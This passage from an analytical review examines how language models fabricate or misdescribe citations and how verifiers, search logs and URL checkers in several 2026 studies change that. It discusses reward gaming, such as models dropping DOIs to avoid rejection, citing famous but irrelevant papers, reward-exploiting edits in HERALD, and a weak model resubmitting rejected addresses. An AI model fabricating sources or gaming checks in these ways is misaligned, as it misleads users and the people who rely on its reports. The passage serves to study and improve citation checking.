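The model did neither, and it cited slightly more at the end than at the start. This is probably because the algorithm learns by comparing answers within a group, which can favour one kind of answer only if the group contains both kinds, as Bottman and Oblomkov show for bluffing. Goyal had kept only training questions that call for cited answers, so presumably almost none of the four answers to a question came without references, and the algorithm had little chance to learn to leave them out. Neither explanation of fabrication predicted that the model would keep citing under a strict checker when admitting ignorance earned more reward than a typical attempt.

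Goyal regards sparse citing as a loophole, but a patient would be better off with two or three real references than with eight that are mostly fake. Answers with a positive reward averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 at step 750. Goyal takes the increase as evidence that the model was not earning its reward through sparse citing. But these averages cover only three of 160 answers (1.9%) before training and four (2.5%) at step 750.

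The clearest change was in the DOIs, which 54% of references included before training and only 14% included at step 750. The verifier can reject a reference because its DOI leads to a different paper, so leaving the DOI out is safer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping wrong DOIs from references to real papers, and the reported figures don't separate this from better recall. Either way, the references became harder for readers to check, because a DOI leads straight to the paper.

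These results all come from single training runs. Goyal also picked the best version using the same 40 questions that measure its improvement, which probably overstates that improvement. The project provides little evidence about how a much larger model, or one that could search, would respond to the same reward.

### References that must come from the model's own search

When a model searches before it writes, a program can check its references against the search results instead of the whole literature. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, used this check to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, to write peer reviews of machine learning papers. Outside databases would have been too slow for training, so they built their own index of 593,092 computer science papers.

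The instructions require the model to search this index at least once. After the model writes the review, a program compares each reference with the log of search results and accepts it only if the title and identifier match an entry. The review loses a point if even one reference is from outside the log. Because the log lists every source the model may cite, a failed match can't be due to a gap in the database.

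The average score on this check rose from −0.82 to 0.86. The scale suggests that a review with no outside references scores +1, though Su and colleagues don't state this. If so, the share of such reviews rose from about 9% to about 93%. The model learned the required section headings and the right amount of searching within 100 steps, but its score on this check kept improving until close to the end of training at 800 steps.

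The score isn't a fabrication rate, because a real paper that the model remembers but didn't retrieve also fails the check. An unknown share of the original failures were therefore genuine references. The model also had an easier task than Goyal's, since the reward typically allowed it only two to five references, and it could take them from the search results. Su and colleagues still see occasional fabricated citations and misattributed claims in its output.

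Their test with human judges is relevant to the approval explanation. Annotators chose between a model's review and a human reviewer's on overall quality, including correctness and rigour. They preferred the original model's reviews 80% of the time and the trained model's 85%. GPT-5.2, which scored −0.46 on the reference check, won 90% of its comparisons. The percentages are all multiples of five, so there were probably few comparisons. Still, preferences hardly differed between the original and trained models, although the original's references nearly always failed the check and the trained model's nearly always passed. People judging a whole review apparently give little weight to something they would have to look up.

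### Web addresses in commercial assistants

Web addresses are among the easiest citations to check, because a program only has to request the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses that ten commercial systems with web access gave in answer to research questions. If a page did not load, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted the address as fabricated if there was no copy, since a copy would have shown that the page once existed.

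Eight of the systems were assistants with a search tool, and they fabricated between 3% and 9% of their addresses. The other two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5% of its addresses, and Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, fabricated 13.3%. Google's agent gave an average of 113 addresses per report, of which about 15 probably never existed.

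Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high. The archive hasn't saved every page, and a real page that it missed would count as fabricated once it went offline. The error could be large for the smaller samples, some of which have only 300 to 400 addresses.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these fabrications well, because the systems could search for real pages. About 60% of the dead addresses from the two Claude models had a saved copy, as one would expect if the search had returned out-of-date results. None of the dead addresses from four OpenAI models had one, and Rao and colleagues suspect that these models were not taking addresses from search results at all. A model can write an address token by token, as it writes a case citation, unless the developer restricts it to pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues recommend that restriction.

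The price of checking doesn't explain the fabricated addresses well either. Rao and colleagues' checking program, urlhealth, is 83 lines of code, and companies that could afford to build a deep research agent could have run something similar on every answer. More likely, nobody had made such a check part of the product.

Rao and colleagues then gave the program to three models as a tool. Each model answered 435 questions and could check its addresses as it worked, then replace or remove any that failed.

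| Model | Broken addresses without the tool | With the tool | Addresses the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This effect is much larger than Goyal's, although the final figures are probably too low. For GPT-5.1, a separate breakdown lists 0.6% of addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely fabricated. That breakdown covers all the addresses the model proposed, so it may include some the model later removed. The tool also couldn't classify pages that block programs or sit behind a paywall. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. At that rate, GPT-5.1's unclassified addresses would add about two percentage points to its share of broken addresses.

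Some of the improvement seems to come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question in the study's main survey and 11 in the experiment with the tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 and 18. The survey used more questions and a different set-up, so the tool may not be the only reason for the drop. Citing less is a reasonable response to being checked, though Goyal's model never learned to do it.

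The tool was not enough for a weaker model. In a preliminary run, GPT-5-nano called the checker and then proposed the rejected addresses again. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 fabricated addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work. Feldman likewise filed another non-existent citation after MacMull had pointed out the earlier ones.

In a simpler design, the program would delete any address that fails its check, without involving the model. This would remove nearly every address that the program can identify as broken, but it could leave a claim without a source.

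### Real papers with wrong details

A check that a paper exists can pass a reference with the wrong journal, year or page. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how common such errors are by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the full bibliographic entries of 931 real papers. The models received each paper's title and first author and could search the web for the rest. They had little opportunity to invent a paper, so the test measures errors that a search by title would miss.

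Of about 23,000 details, 83.6% were correct and 10.1% were missing. Only 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% came from a different paper. But the errors were spread so widely that only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The models did much worse on obscure and recent papers.

| Papers | All details correct | Page numbers correct | DOI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
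| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 52.2% |

(The first column is the share of individual details that were correct, not of whole entries.)

Search reduced the effect of obscurity but did not remove it. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, but Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they have search results, and remember popular papers better. Recent papers may also be harder to find, since search engines and databases take time to list them.

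They then added a program that fetches a paper's official record from publishers' databases. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while they searched. This corrected 43% of their errors but introduced errors into 4.8% of the details that had been right. In the other, the model wrote its entry first, then a separate step fetched the record and gave it to the model with instructions to copy the official details. Across all three models, this corrected 52% of the errors and introduced errors into 0.8% of the correct details. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%. As with web addresses, the check seems to work better when the model has less control over how it is used.

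A user would probably see less improvement than the researchers measured. The separate step looked up each paper by the address or DOI already in the researchers' dataset, so it did not depend on the model to find the right paper. Much of the answer key also came from the same program, so entries corrected from that source were likely to match the key better.

### From fabricated to misdescribed citations

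Legal research products have for years searched a database of real decisions before answering, which is equivalent to an easy check that a case exists. Naboulsi cites tests by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which such products hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time, and takes this as evidence that fabrication persists. But Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it gets the law wrong or cites a source that doesn't support it, and either can happen when every cited case is real. Their figures therefore show that many errors remain even with a database, but they don't measure how often these products invent cases.

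An existence check might encourage misdescribed citations as well as miss them. If a model is rewarded for citing real sources, whether or not they are relevant, it can score better by citing something famous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked about an obscure topic has a 20% chance of correctly naming a paper that answers the question but a 90% chance of correctly naming a well-known paper on a related subject. With 1 point for a real reference and −2 for a fabricated one, as in Goyal's project, trying to cite the right paper scores $0.2 - 1.6 = -1.4$ on average, and trying to cite the well-known one scores $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$.

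If a support check catches a share $s$ of the irrelevant papers and gives them −2 as well, the well-known paper scores $0.7 - 2.7s$ on average. That is better than the −1 for citing nothing until the check catches 63% of irrelevant papers. So the argument about unchecked approval also applies to citing irrelevant papers, an error that takes longer to detect.

In one of Goyal's examples, the question was how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. Before training, the model cited a study on that subject. At step 750, it cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* also rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. But the reward fell more on the cannabidiol question than on any other, so the example isn't typical, and Goyal did not measure relevance across all the answers.

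A reward that demands proof of retrieval can have a similar weakness. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, edited saved answers from search assistants and tested whether the reward scored the edited versions at least as highly. No edit that used an invented source succeeded, because the reward already penalised those heavily. The penalty was lighter for real documents that the assistant had never retrieved, and between 4% and 7% of those edits succeeded, depending on how the researchers chose the document. Making that penalty heavier stopped all such edits on the 593 questions tested. A broader set of penalties let about 3% through, because an edit could incur one penalty while escaping another.

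These edits show what the reward would allow, but models may seldom make such changes unprompted. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the heavier penalty, the fault occurred in only 18 of 58,368 training answers, and the finished model committed it no less often than one trained without the penalty. The share of citations that did not support the answer fell slightly, by 1.7 percentage points. This is the only experiment here that measured support before and after a stricter check, and the check concerned retrieval, not whether the cited sources existed.

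Court records could in principle show whether lawyers' errors are shifting in the same way, but the share of each type would be misleading. Fabricated citations made up 53% of the errors in LawDistrict's breakdown. If better tools removed nine tenths of them and changed nothing else, misdescribed citations would rise to about 90% of the errors even though their number stayed the same. Better evidence of a shift would be an increase in misdescribed citations per filing, provided opponents looked for them as carefully as before.

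Better checks on whether cited cases exist may lead people to read briefs less carefully. An opponent who finds an invented case has reason to read the rest of the brief closely. If every case exists, the opponent gets no such warning and has to open the opinions to find anything wrong.

Programs can help with that reading, but less reliably than with look-ups. Rao and colleagues mention a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which only 51.5% of the sentences written by AI search engines were fully supported by their citations, and CiteGuard, a 2026 program that attributes claims to the right sources 68% of the time, close to the 70% that people achieve. If people are wrong 30% of the time, their judgements are a much weaker basis for a reward than a match in Crossref. A developer can now have a program check whether every citation exists, but still has to pay somebody with the right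 training to say what the sources mean.
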